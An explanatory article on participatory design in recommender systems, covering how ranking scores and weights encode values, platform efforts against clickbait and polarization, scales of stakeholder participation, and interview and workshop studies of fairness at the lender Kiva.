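# Participatory design in recommender systems as a way to learn stakeholders' values

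## Recommender systems, values and participatory design

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a collection too large to browse. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next song or video, arrange products in online shops and suggest borrowers on lending sites. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query. A place near the top of the list brings attention and often money, so the order matters both to the people who read the list and to those whose work it includes or leaves out.

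In participatory design, the people affected by a technology share decisions with its designers. Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed it in the 1970s, when computers were arriving in factories and offices. Researchers have since applied it to recommender systems, because whoever sets up a ranking has to decide what counts as a good recommendation, and engineers may not know or share other people's values.

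### How a ranking comes about

Most large recommenders gather candidate items, predict how the user will respond to each, and sort them. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* publicly describes one such recommender. The software collects a portion of the public photos and videos that comply with Instagram's rules, draws on signals such as what the user has recently liked or followed, and orders the items by predicted interest. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), gathering cuts possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand, and prediction may then use hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the moment. After sorting, many systems re-rank the top items against one another, for instance to keep one topic from filling the screen.

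A recommender system orders items by a ranking score, usually a weighted sum of predictions. In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major social media platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* A model estimated the probability of several reactions to each post, and the software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added up the results and put the posts with the highest totals first. Much was missing from the published code, but an accompanying file listed weights. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* relays a former Facebook data scientist's reading of them, in which a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets.

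Those three weights are enough for a worked example. The posts and the probabilities here are invented.

| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Retweet (weight 1) | Reply (weight 27) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.44 |
| A report on the local school budget | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.235 |
| An insult aimed at a football club | 4% | 1% | 5% | 0.02 + 0.01 + 1.35 = 1.38 |

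The insult comes first, the photo second and the budget report last. If the weight of a reply is cut from 27 to 1, the photo scores 0.18, the report 0.105 and the insult 0.08. The insult drops from first place to last, although the posts, the reader and the predictions have not changed. Choosing a weight of 27 therefore amounts to a judgement about what a feed is for, whether or not anybody at the company discussed it in those terms.

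X has since changed how it predicts reactions. The code that X (2026) published in January and updated in May uses a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The score is still a weighted combination of the predicted reactions.

Clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time are collectively called engagement. Stray, Halevy and their co-authors define engagement as behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This correlation can fail. For example, when people reply to an insult because it annoys them, their replies still raise its ranking score. Operators know this, so many scores also include terms unrelated to engagement, such as the credibility of a source.

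### Whose values

Stray and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work on technology design, define values as what a person or group considers important in life. A recommender is aligned with values to the extent that its selections serve what the relevant people consider important, beyond what they click on. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which argues for participation, identifies those people as users, system designers and society as a whole.

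Values can conflict even when a recommender serves a single user. Suppose a platform can infer that somebody has an eating disorder, and that person asks for dieting videos. Respecting the user's control would mean showing the videos, while concern for the user's health would mean withholding them. Free expression and safety conflict in a similar way on any social network. Somebody must also turn a word like "diversity" into a quantity that software can compute, and whoever picks the quantity has considerable influence over what the recommender does. The 2022 survey's list of values came from existing compilations and its authors' judgement, and was refined with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies, universities, media and civil society groups. These members are a broad group of professionals, but they poorly represent the people who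 use recommender systems.

Add everyone else with a stake and the difficulty grows. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, sort stakeholders by where they stand in relation to a recommendation, with music streaming as their main illustration:

- Consumers receive the recommendations. A listener may want enjoyment, but also well-being or a wider knowledge of music.
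- Providers stand behind the recommended items, as artists and record labels do. They want income and an audience.
- Upstream stakeholders depend on providers. A songwriter earns royalties when the service plays somebody else's recording of the song.
- Downstream stakeholders feel the effects of what consumers choose, like the owner of a concert hall where a recommended band might play.
- The operator runs the system and wants revenue and loyal customers.
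- Third parties never touch the system but have an interest in it. In job recommendation, a public agency that enforces the law against discrimination is one.

Stakeholders in a recommender system have conflicting goals. A streaming service may earn more by promoting famous artists, but this hurts little-known artists who are trying to build an audience. Other groups are stakeholders too. A news recommender affects the communities its articles describe, and route suggestions can send traffic through quiet streets whose residents don't use the app.

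Engagement data does not show what these last groups value, and a better prediction model cannot fix that. A resident who does not use the navigation app leaves no clicks in it, and a listener's skips and replays do not show what a songwriter considers fair. Burke and colleagues note that the usual research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone but the consumer. To learn what the others value, someone has to ask them or give them a part in the decision.

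### From Scandinavian workplaces to AI

In *User Participation and Democracy*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995) recount the history of participatory design as members of one branch of the research. Around 1960, Norway's union federation and its employers' federation began a joint programme on industrial democracy. The employers hoped for efficiency and the unions for more power on the shop floor. One result was a 1977 working environment act, which gave workers a right to information about the systems that planned their work and stressed their part in designing those systems.

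The first openly political project ran from 1971 to 1973, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union set out to examine new technology from the workers' side. It led to technology agreements, the first at the firm Viking Askim in 1973, and to textbooks and vocational training programmes on technology. Projects in Sweden and Denmark followed, on the premise that workers and owners have opposed interests and that researchers should strengthen the weaker side.

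Strong unions were not enough while vendors controlled which systems were available. So from 1981 to 1984, the UTOPIA project worked with the Nordic Graphical Union to try to design an alternative computer system for page make-up and image processing in newspapers. Written system descriptions failed because the graphical workers found them too abstract, but mock-ups worked better. The team used paper boxes for the mouse and the laser printer and large drawings for the screens, and the workers showed what they did instead of having to describe it. Learning people's values poses the same problem, since people reveal much of what they know about their own standards only when they handle a concrete case.

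UTOPIA also had two failings that are relevant to recommender systems. First, a vendor built a pilot system that some newspapers tested, but the vendor ran short of capital and no commercial product followed. Second, the union represented only one trade. The women who typed journalists' copy into the machines had their own interests in how the new technology would divide the work, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of those interests in the agreements the project approved.

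There are three customary reasons for user participation: it improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it lowers resistance by giving people realistic expectations, and it honours their democratic right to a say in decisions about their own work. Only the first two depend on results, so someone who holds the third will want participation even when it doesn't change the product. Participation, or taking part in design work, is also distinct from influence, the power to make design decisions, and a person can participate a great deal without having any influence.

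Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Participatory AI* that the conditions of the 1970s have returned now that AI automates intellectual work. They mostly discuss systems built on top of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, rather than the models themselves, because training one can cost more than a billion dollars and no community process can match that. But they also show that large projects can sometimes be participatory, citing one that produced machine translation for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training.

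Participants in AI projects seldom influence the model itself. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, the data features it used, its objective or its decision thresholds. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 projects and found participation in problem definition in 85, governance in 72, model training in 16 and model development in 9. These projects were identified from public documents, found mainly through English and German searches, so the counts cannot show how common each kind of participation is worldwide. Still, both studies found the same pattern, which matters more for recommenders than for other AI systems because a ranking's values lie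 largely in its objective and weights.

### Four levels of participation

Users have a small role in conventional recommender development. Designers have an idea, try it on stored data, perhaps show it to a few people, and then run an A/B test, in which two groups of users get different versions and the company compares their behaviour. Users judge the design mostly by clicking. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that stakeholders should be full co-designers. Building on work by Delgado and others, they set out a scale of four levels of participation above the conventional approach.

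**Consultation** means asking people informally for their opinions or preferences. For example, a music service might hold focus groups with listeners and artists, hear that artists want their new songs recommended ahead of their old hits, and then decide by itself what to do.

**Involvement** gives people a more substantial chance to contribute, though the designers still frame the decision. The same service might invite artists to a workshop, show them two draft measures of fair exposure and revise the measures after their comments. A single workshop on material the designers prepared counts as involvement but not as a higher level of participation.

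**Participation**, in the scale's narrow sense, lets people guide the design process and even set its agenda. Ekstrand and several co-authors have worked on tools that help schoolteachers find non-fiction for their pupils. In interviews, teachers complained that search engines led them to texts behind paywalls, and they wanted to filter by reading level and find free material that fits the curriculum. Interviews alone are consultation, but the project would reach the level of participation if teachers went on to lead the design and decide what the recommender optimises and how to test it.

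**Co-production** gives stakeholders an equal say over goals and outcomes, including whether to launch the system. An artists' collective that commissions a recommender to help clients choose among its members' work would start with co-production, because both the idea and the authority came from the artists.

The scale measures how much authority people hold. It does not measure how good the resulting recommendations are, and Delgado and colleagues say of their similar scheme that handing over ownership need not be the right goal for every project. Whether a higher level yields a better ranking is a matter for evidence. (Critics add that some projects advertise a higher level than they reach.)

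### Power to, power over, and when

Many platforms already offer users some control, such as a button to hide a post, a list of muted words or a choice of topics. Ekstrand and co-authors distinguish this control from a share in design, using two terms from *Empowering Resignation* (Seberger, Llavore and colleagues, 2021), a study of how people feel about invasive apps. "Power to" is a person's capacity to act within a given setting. "Power over" is the ability to make others act as one wishes, and so to determine the setting in which they use their own power. The people in that study could make choices about their privacy and accepted responsibility for it, but others set the terms, and they were resigned to giving up their data.

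In the worked example, a user who mutes the football club exercises "power to". Muting removes the insult from that user's feed, but the reply weight stays at 27 for everyone, including that user, so insults about other clubs will still appear. "Power over" would mean having a say in the weight itself, or in whether replies should count at all.

Stakeholders can participate in a recommender system's design or in its operation. Participation in design takes place before launch or during a redesign, when people help to set goals, weights and tests. Participation in operation means continuing influence on a system that is already running. Posts and users change, so weights that workshop participants agreed on one year may produce a feed that they would reject the next. Ekstrand and co-authors therefore want stakeholders to help decide what the operator monitors, to review the system's behaviour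 regularly and to propose changes or removals. For both phases, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) counts influence as participation only if it is documented and can be linked to a change in the system or its governance. Reports of harm from a running system qualify if they lead to such a change.

Either kind of power can occur in either phase. A settings page gives users "power to" during operation. A standing panel of users and artists that reset the recommender's weights every few months would also act during operation, but it would have "power over". *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) aims to improve feedback tools, but it warns developers against treating ratings and surveys as the only way for users to take part.

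Participatory design takes time and money, and platforms have a cheaper alternative. They can pay people to label examples of one property, such as clickbait, train a classifier to detect it, and raise or lower the scores of the items it flags. For anyone who wants participation for its results, it has to justify the extra cost. That depends on whether involving stakeholders captures values that such classifiers miss, and whether it changes outcomes, meaning what people see, receive or earn once the system runs. A project can capture values without changing outcomes. UTOPIA, for example, drew out what graphical workers knew about their craft but left them without a product to use.

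## How platforms teach a ranking one value at a time

In 2021, Stray and colleagues collected cases in which Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and other companies had changed a recommender to promote a value such as accuracy, fairness or well-being. Most cases followed much the same procedure, built around a classifier trained on human labels, which they named values engineering. Each classifier covers a single property, so the work has to be repeated for each new value.

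A round has three phases. Designers first identify a problem and form a concept of it, then operationalise the concept (turn it into something software can measure), and finally adjust the recommender. Clickbait, or headlines that mislead or tease readers into clicking, was one of the first problems to go through all three phases.

### Identifying and labelling clickbait

Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely a user was to click on them, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines regardless of the article's quality. In August 2016, Facebook said it wanted fewer such headlines because people had said they liked authentic stories most (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*).

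"Authentic" is too vague to label, so a team at Facebook settled on two tests, which Fortune (2016) quotes. The first is whether the headline withholds information that the reader needs to understand what the article is about. The second is whether it exaggerates and so creates misleading expectations. Facebook made up an example of the first fault, a headline about a man who puts garlic in his shoes at bedtime, which calls the results hard to believe but leaves them out. A headline announcing that apples are bad for you exaggerates if the article only warns against eating too many a day.

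Companies had already tried to catch clickbait with simpler measures. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list, assuming that a disappointed reader returns quickly. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. According to Stray and co-authors, such hand-made measures usually fail to capture even a fairly simple and uncontroversial concept. A classifier does better because it combines far more human feedback with a more flexible model.

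Facebook sorted tens of thousands of headlines by the two tests. eWeek's *Facebook Updates Algorithm to Combat Clickbait in News Feeds* describes how the company used them to build a classifier that looked for phrases typical of clickbait and the sites they came from. The 2016 change penalised whole pages that posted clickbait. Digiday's *What to know about Facebook’s war on clickbait* reports that a follow-up the next year reduced the reach of individual posts. Facebook had introduced its dwell-time and sharing measures in 2014, so it spent about three years on clickbait, which almost nobody defends.

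Even a good measure stops measuring the same thing once people know that something depends on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Publishers who lose readers because of a clickbait penalty have a reason to write teasing headlines unlike those the classifier was trained on. If they do, the company needs new labels.

### Adjusting the ranking

Designers can use the classifier at three stages. In training, engineers can make low clickbait one of the ranking model's objectives, alongside clicks or viewing time. When deciding what to launch, a company can measure how much clickbait its users see and favor product changes that reduce it, even if the ranking formula has no clickbait term. When serving a feed, the software can remove an item or change its score.

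Adjustment at serving is the easiest to follow in numbers. Suppose an operator uses this formula, with invented values:

score = predicted engagement − 0.2 × clickbait probability

| Post | Predicted engagement | Clickbait probability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Y | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The penalty moves post Y ahead of post X. Post X leads by 0.08 on engagement, but its clickbait probability is 0.7 higher, so the order reverses at any weight above 0.08 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.11. With a weight of 0.1, post X would still rank first, scoring 0.22 to post Y's 0.21.

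The classifier produces the probabilities, and more or better labels can improve them. The 0.2 represents how much engagement the operator will give up to avoid clickbait, which can't be learned from labelled headlines, however many there are.

In large companies, staff settle such questions among themselves. The 2022 survey by Stray and colleagues, which draws on its authors' experience at several platforms, describes an imaginary news recommender whose designers want more political diversity. The team looks for unintended consequences, develops a metric, compares product designs, builds one and tests it. If diversity improves but engagement or some other measure drops, internal stakeholders negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If the change goes ahead, the team may set "guardrails", numerical limits on how much of the gain later changes may undo. Product teams typically choose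 the metric, though outsiders have helped to choose it in some experiments.

### How well it works

Some of the best evidence about clickbait penalties comes from tests that removed them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, compiled public and leaked results after a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. Facebook had removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, and the terms for clickbait and "ad farms" made the most difference. After a month, these users were slightly more active than everyone else and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the scores of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above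 that of a comparison group.

So the penalties eventually served the companies' own interests, and probably those of users who kept coming back. But the tests platforms use to make launch decisions typically run for one or two weeks, which is too short to show this. A company that judged a clickbait penalty by engagement in such a test could easily reject it.

Hostility between political parties is a much harder target than clickbait. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a classifier can affect it. Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the other party. The paper reports an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that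 intercepted their feeds and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a large language model scored the political posts and software reordered the feeds.

The score counted how many of eight attitudes a post expressed, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed four or more was flagged (Piccardi et al., 2024 preprint). Before the intervention began, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

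The study had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans in the United States who used X on a computer and had at least 5% political posts in their feeds. The researchers ran two parallel experiments and randomly assigned the participants in each to a treatment or to a control group with an unaltered feed. In the first experiment, with 727 people, the treatment moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. After three days without any change, the re-ranking ran for seven days. It cut exposure to flagged posts by 91% in the first experiment and raised it by 23% in the second. People who scrolled far enough could still reach the demoted posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team chose not to remove posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

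Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100. These are the differences from the control groups, in points:

| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in a survey afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

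The researchers estimate that a shift of two points is about as large as the change in American partisan feeling over three years. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The treatment also did not significantly change how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things.

A shift of two points out of 100 is small, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-point estimate runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment. But random assignment makes causes other than the ranking unlikely. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

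Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a longer and larger experiment, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They again used a browser extension, altering users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds over six months. They split 9,386 people between a control group and five new rankings, all built on language-model classifiers. Two rankings moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, the fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both groups, and the fifth added news from credible outlets.

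Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. These effects are small, but Cunningham and co-authors had found that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as polarization or well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A platform could also keep such a ranking running for all its users indefinitely.

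The news ranking was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news. It had no detectable effect on that knowledge, but it reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of the five rankings. People also reported worse experiences on the platforms with this ranking and with the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they raise the possibility that both rankings replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they did not follow.

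Single-issue classifiers can therefore bring even a contested value into a feed with little loss of engagement. In both experiments, though, researchers chose the value, and the people whose feeds changed only agreed to take part. Piccardi and co-authors took their eight attitudes from an earlier study of threats to American democracy. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academics submitted proposals, expert judges ranked them, and the organisers added two rankings of their own.

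### The case for bringing stakeholders in

Stray and colleagues made three complaints about values engineering in 2021. They argued that it is reactive, with companies addressing problems one at a time, often once they are widespread, and that a remedy can cause the next problem. For example, a company that switches from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction. YouTube made roughly this switch in 2012, when it added watch time to clicks.

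The process is also slow, because the user research, metrics, data sets and training for each concept can take months or years. Billions of people in millions of communities have more concerns than any company could address at that speed.

This complaint has lost some of its force, because a rough classifier for a value is now easy to build once somebody can describe the value in words. In 2016, Facebook needed tens of thousands of sorted headlines to detect clickbait. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out posts that "challenge political stereotypes", a far subtler category. Researchers still have to compare a language model's ratings with human judgements, as the group behind the X experiment did in earlier work.

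The remaining complaint, which has if anything become more important, is that only problems designers notice enter the process. This favours problems that affect designers and the people they know, as well as designers' own moral views. Cheaper classifiers don't fix this, since they let the same people act on more of their own concerns.

As a remedy, Stray and co-authors want users to be involved in the initial design, with more control over routine operation and good ways to raise new issues. They admit that it is hard to identify everyone with a stake, include them, and settle the conflicts between them. Their one worked example of participation is a food donation service whose stakeholders helped build its matching algorithm. They also recommend approaches that don't require shared decisions, such as showing people a summary of a month's recommendations and asking whether it matched their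 goals. Their paper makes a good case that values engineering has gaps, but in 2021 the idea that participation would fill them was mostly a hope.

Ekstrand and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper, arguing that a process in which users only evaluate the designers' ideas puts the design team's values first and the team's impression of everyone else's values second. When the aim is social good, they see a risk of paternalism, in which an organisation imposes its idea of the good on people who do not share it. Two of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's rankings gave users a poorer experience, which is the sort of result they would worry about, though it does not prove them right.

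Co-design, the proposed remedy, would give stakeholders authority over the criteria for including and prioritising items, the data the recommender uses, the terms on which people can opt out, and the objective function, which is the quantity the model learns to maximise. Professional designers would still advise on what is technically possible, but they would no longer make the final decisions. The paper acknowledges that evaluation metrics confuse even experienced designers, that commercial platforms have to earn money, and that nobody can assemble a manageable group that represents a global population. It predicts that participation will begin with small systems that serve a well-defined purpose.

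Many platforms ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and include the prediction in the ranking score. These surveys can pick up things that clicks do not, and Cunningham and co-authors consider wider use of them one of the most promising steps available. But they also report that several platforms tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agreed with the platforms' existing quality measures. A platform can then use a harmless-sounding question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users who answer a question selected this way supply data but have no influence on what counts as quality.

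### Four ways to miss a value

A ranking can fail to reflect a value because nobody identified it, the labels are based on one group's view of it, it is a property of a whole list or market, or it has to be traded off against another value. Better classifiers help with some of these failures, and participation helps with others.

A platform can't train a classifier to detect a value that nobody has identified, because there is nothing to label. In an example from the survey by Stray and colleagues, one post about football may help friends arrange an evening together, while another reports the scores. A topic classifier puts both under "football", however accurate it is. No one will ask for a model that tells the two posts apart until someone suggests that a feed should help people to meet. This is the most plausible use for participation, because people outside the company can raise matters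 that nobody inside it has thought of, if they are given room to do so. Meta's regular survey of bad experiences on Facebook and Instagram asked about known problems such as bullying, nudity and misinformation, so it was poorly suited to finding new ones. The choice of participants matters just as much. In the UTOPIA project, the graphical workers' union did not raise the typists' concerns.

Labels can be wrong even when everyone agrees that a problem exists. Many platforms have harassment classifiers trained on the judgements of outside labellers, and these do not necessarily detect what users experience as harassment. Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons. Sometimes the classifier makes a mistake, and a better one would help. Sometimes the harm depends on context, such as the history between two people, and richer data might help. For example, models of "toxic" conversation on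 Twitter became more accurate when researchers included the network of connections between users. Sometimes the platform and its users define harassment differently.

A more accurate classifier does not resolve a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Suppose ten people label a comment, and two of them recognise a slur that the other eight don't know. A majority vote labels the comment harmless, and an improved classifier will predict that label with more confidence. To fix this, the operator has to change the labellers, the instructions or the way it combines their answers. People with relevant experience could help with all three. For example, Ekstrand and colleagues mention recommenders that confuse posts supporting recovery from eating disorders with posts promoting the disorders, a distinction that people in recovery are well placed to explain. An operator could get much of this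 help by hiring a wider range of labellers, without giving them much power. But even with a wider range of labellers, someone has to decide whose judgement counts when informed people still disagree.

Some values can't be measured one item at a time. Ten articles may each be accurate and well written and still all take the same political side. A score computed for each article separately can't reflect this, because diversity is a property of the set. Fairness to providers sometimes can't be judged even from a complete list. If two musicians have predicted scores of 0.81 and 0.80 for each of 1,000 listeners, sorting by score puts the first musician on top for every listener, although each list looks reasonable on its own.

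Much of the solution is technical. Raters can judge sets of articles instead of single ones, and engineers can train a model on those judgements, although scoring whole lists takes more computing time. Harm that builds up over weeks can also be addressed technically. One diet video may be harmless to someone who would be hurt by an endless stream of them. The survey by Stray and colleagues describes a method that measures how much "unhealthy" content the most exposed users receive and trains the recommender to reduce it, with better results for both the worst-off and the average user. Participants could not have found that solution by looking at their own feeds, and the second musician cannot tell from one listener's list how the other 999 look. They would need figures about the system as a whole before they could help decide what a fair share of attention is or which content counts as unhealthy.

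A trade-off would remain even if every classifier were perfect. In the example of posts X and Y, the operator would still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.2 even with flawless clickbait probabilities. Similarly, the designers of a news ranking that lowers hostility but makes the feed less pleasant must decide how much pleasantness to give up for a given drop in hostility, and measurements cannot settle that. Giving several goals to a language model does not remove the problem. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports tests in which a post's topic and its partisan leaning pulled in opposite directions. The tests showed which of the two the model followed, but not what produced that weighting, which nobody had chosen.

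Participation suits trade-offs because they depend on what people would rather give up. If the weights can differ from person to person, each user can set their own, as in one later system that combines many classifiers using weights the user chooses. A weight that applies to everyone is harder to set, because people will disagree about it and the group needs a rule for turning their answers into one number. Some people will lose under that rule, but taking part may still matter to them. Stray and colleagues point out that two metrics can perform identically without being interchangeable, because stakeholders must also be able to accept how a metric came about. A panel of readers and publishers that examined posts X and Y might well choose a penalty of 0.2 too. The feed would be the same, but a publisher whose post dropped to second place would know who had set the penalty and could ask them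 why.

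## Workshops and interviews that set what a recommender is measured on

Product teams usually choose the metrics a company uses to judge a new ranking. In several research projects, researchers have tried to give stakeholders a say in that choice. They use interviews and workshops, before or during engineering, to find out what people want from a recommender and how to tell whether they are getting it.

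Burke and colleagues get from a value to a metric in steps. A value gives rise to goals, each goal suggests things to measure, and each measure needs a metric, meaning an exact calculation. In their music streaming example, one of the listener's goals is personal development, and a possible measure is the listener's knowledge of music. An engineer might then count the genres in which the listener has played at least ten songs. Each step can lose part of what the value meant, since a person can play ten jazz songs and learn nothing about jazz. An operator can also use such a metric only for auditing, without feeding it back into the algorithm, and then the ranking won't change unless somebody acts on the result.

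### What Kiva's staff mean by fairness

Much of this work concerns Kiva, a US non-profit through which members of the public lend small sums, most often $25, to people with poor access to finance. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries. A loan request typically stays on the site for thirty days or until lenders have covered it. Lenders find requests through search, emails and a page of carousels, which are themed rows of ten to twelve loans. Most carousels order their loans by what the lender has funded before.

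Outside the United States, local lending partners work with borrowers and often give them their loans before Kiva's lenders have contributed anything. If a request then isn't funded on the site, the borrower already has the loan, but the partner has less money for its next borrowers. Kiva's ranking therefore affects people who are not on the site yet.

Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams about how they apply fairness in their work. The researchers sorted the answers into four "fairness logics", which they took from ethical theory:

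- Consequences. Kiva should do the most good by promoting loans that change borrowers' lives, or the least harm by promoting loans that borrowers will probably repay.
- Equal opportunity. People whom the financial system has excluded should come first.
- Character. Lenders judge for themselves who deserves a loan.
- Duty. Kiva should set proper rules and keep to them, although staff disagreed about which rules those are.

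Each idea can produce a different ranking. Suppose a lender could see three loans, with these invented figures:

| Loan | Predicted appeal to this lender | Chance of repayment | Similar loans that reach full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamstress in Kenya | 0.80 | 95% | 96% |
| Farmer in Uganda | 0.74 | 98% | 92% |
| Mechanic in Moldova | 0.66 | 91% | 60% |

The seamstress comes first if the recommender ranks borrowers by the lender's taste, the farmer if it ranks them by low risk, and the mechanic if it aims to help borrowers whom lenders overlook.

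Staff described three conflicts between these ideas. Kiva's research suggested that many high-impact loans are also risky, because helping someone out of financial vulnerability can mean lending to a person who may not be able to repay. One employee disagreed that reducing risk means giving up impact, because a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again.

Equal opportunity also conflicts with lenders' preferences. According to the staff, many lenders prefer to fund women, some dismiss businesses such as beauty salons as unimportant, and loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia fill more slowly than loans in Africa. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, but they get funded more easily on Kiva. An engineer pursuing equal opportunity would therefore promote loans to women to offset the worldwide gap, or loans to men to offset the gap on Kiva. People in a meeting could all support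 equal opportunity without noticing that they disagree about how to measure it.

The last conflict is between equal opportunity and sustaining lending. Lenders who feel pushed towards loans they don't want may leave, and then there is less money for everybody. This was one reason some employees were wary of "playing God". Another replied that Kiva cannot blame the market for unfunded loans, because its own staff wrote the rules and the algorithm that decide which loans lenders see.

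A single-issue classifier could not express most of this. It can easily label a loan as Moldovan, but whether Moldova is short of funding depends on all the other loans on the site and on what lenders have done recently. The interviews are good evidence that one organisation can hold several incompatible definitions of a value it takes seriously. They are much weaker evidence of what borrowers and lenders think, because every account of those groups' views is second-hand. There is also no clear evidence that the interviews changed the ranking. Kiva had a "Spotlighted by Kiva" carousel for loans unlikely to reach full funding, but Smith and colleagues describe it as an existing feature.

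### What people who receive recommendations said

Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) had earlier interviewed 30 students at a US university for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, using Kiva as an example. The study of Kiva's staff calls these students lenders, but the researchers had recruited them as users of recommenders such as Amazon's and Netflix's.

Very few of the students had ever considered whether a recommender treats providers fairly, but after a short discussion many said it mattered to them. They also worried about manipulation, and several wanted the site to tell them when it had adjusted a list for fairness and to let them choose ordinary personalisation instead. One suggested a brief explanation followed by the whole list, with no loan singled out. Sonboli and colleagues warn that people tend to agree with an interviewer, and that few would want to sound indifferent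 to a charity's borrowers. The students' concern about manipulation is more convincing than their support for fairness, because nobody had led them to think that objecting would please the researchers.

The students' wish for a choice is hard to reconcile with equal opportunity for borrowers, because a borrower's chances depend on what all lenders see. If only one lender in ten keeps the fairness option on, loans from a neglected region get roughly a tenth of the extra exposure that Kiva intended. Using the "power to" control their own lists, which the students asked for, would weaken a policy meant to help people who have no control at all.

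### From concerns to indicators

An organisation still has to turn the descriptions it gets from interviews into things it can monitor. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, tried this with nine Kiva employees from five departments in three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. In one, participants planned fair search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva has no data. In the other, they planned fair recommendation emails for existing lenders. In both sessions, they listed everything that mattered, picked the three most important factors, discussed how to weigh them and described what the lender would see.

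The researchers organised the results using a theory from workplace research that separates three kinds of justice. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, procedural justice concerns how decisions are made, and interactional justice concerns whether people are treated with respect. Most fairness metrics in machine learning cover only distributive justice, but the employees cared about all three.

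On procedure, one Kiva employee compared the site to a farmers' market that rotates its vendors between stalls so that everyone gets a good spot at some time of year. Another proposed asking lenders on arrival whether they want to choose loans themselves or have Kiva choose for them. Staff also worried that personalised lists would trap lenders in an echo chamber, although familiar loans may keep lenders coming back, which also helps borrowers. Scoring each loan separately cannot capture rotation or variety.

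The staff talked about photographs when they discussed respectful treatment. A large, clear picture of a smiling face attracts lenders, but some borrowers don't feel like smiling, or come from places where people seldom smile for a camera. Reordering the loans could compensate for a dull photograph, but whether the site portrays somebody with dignity depends on the page itself rather than the ranking.

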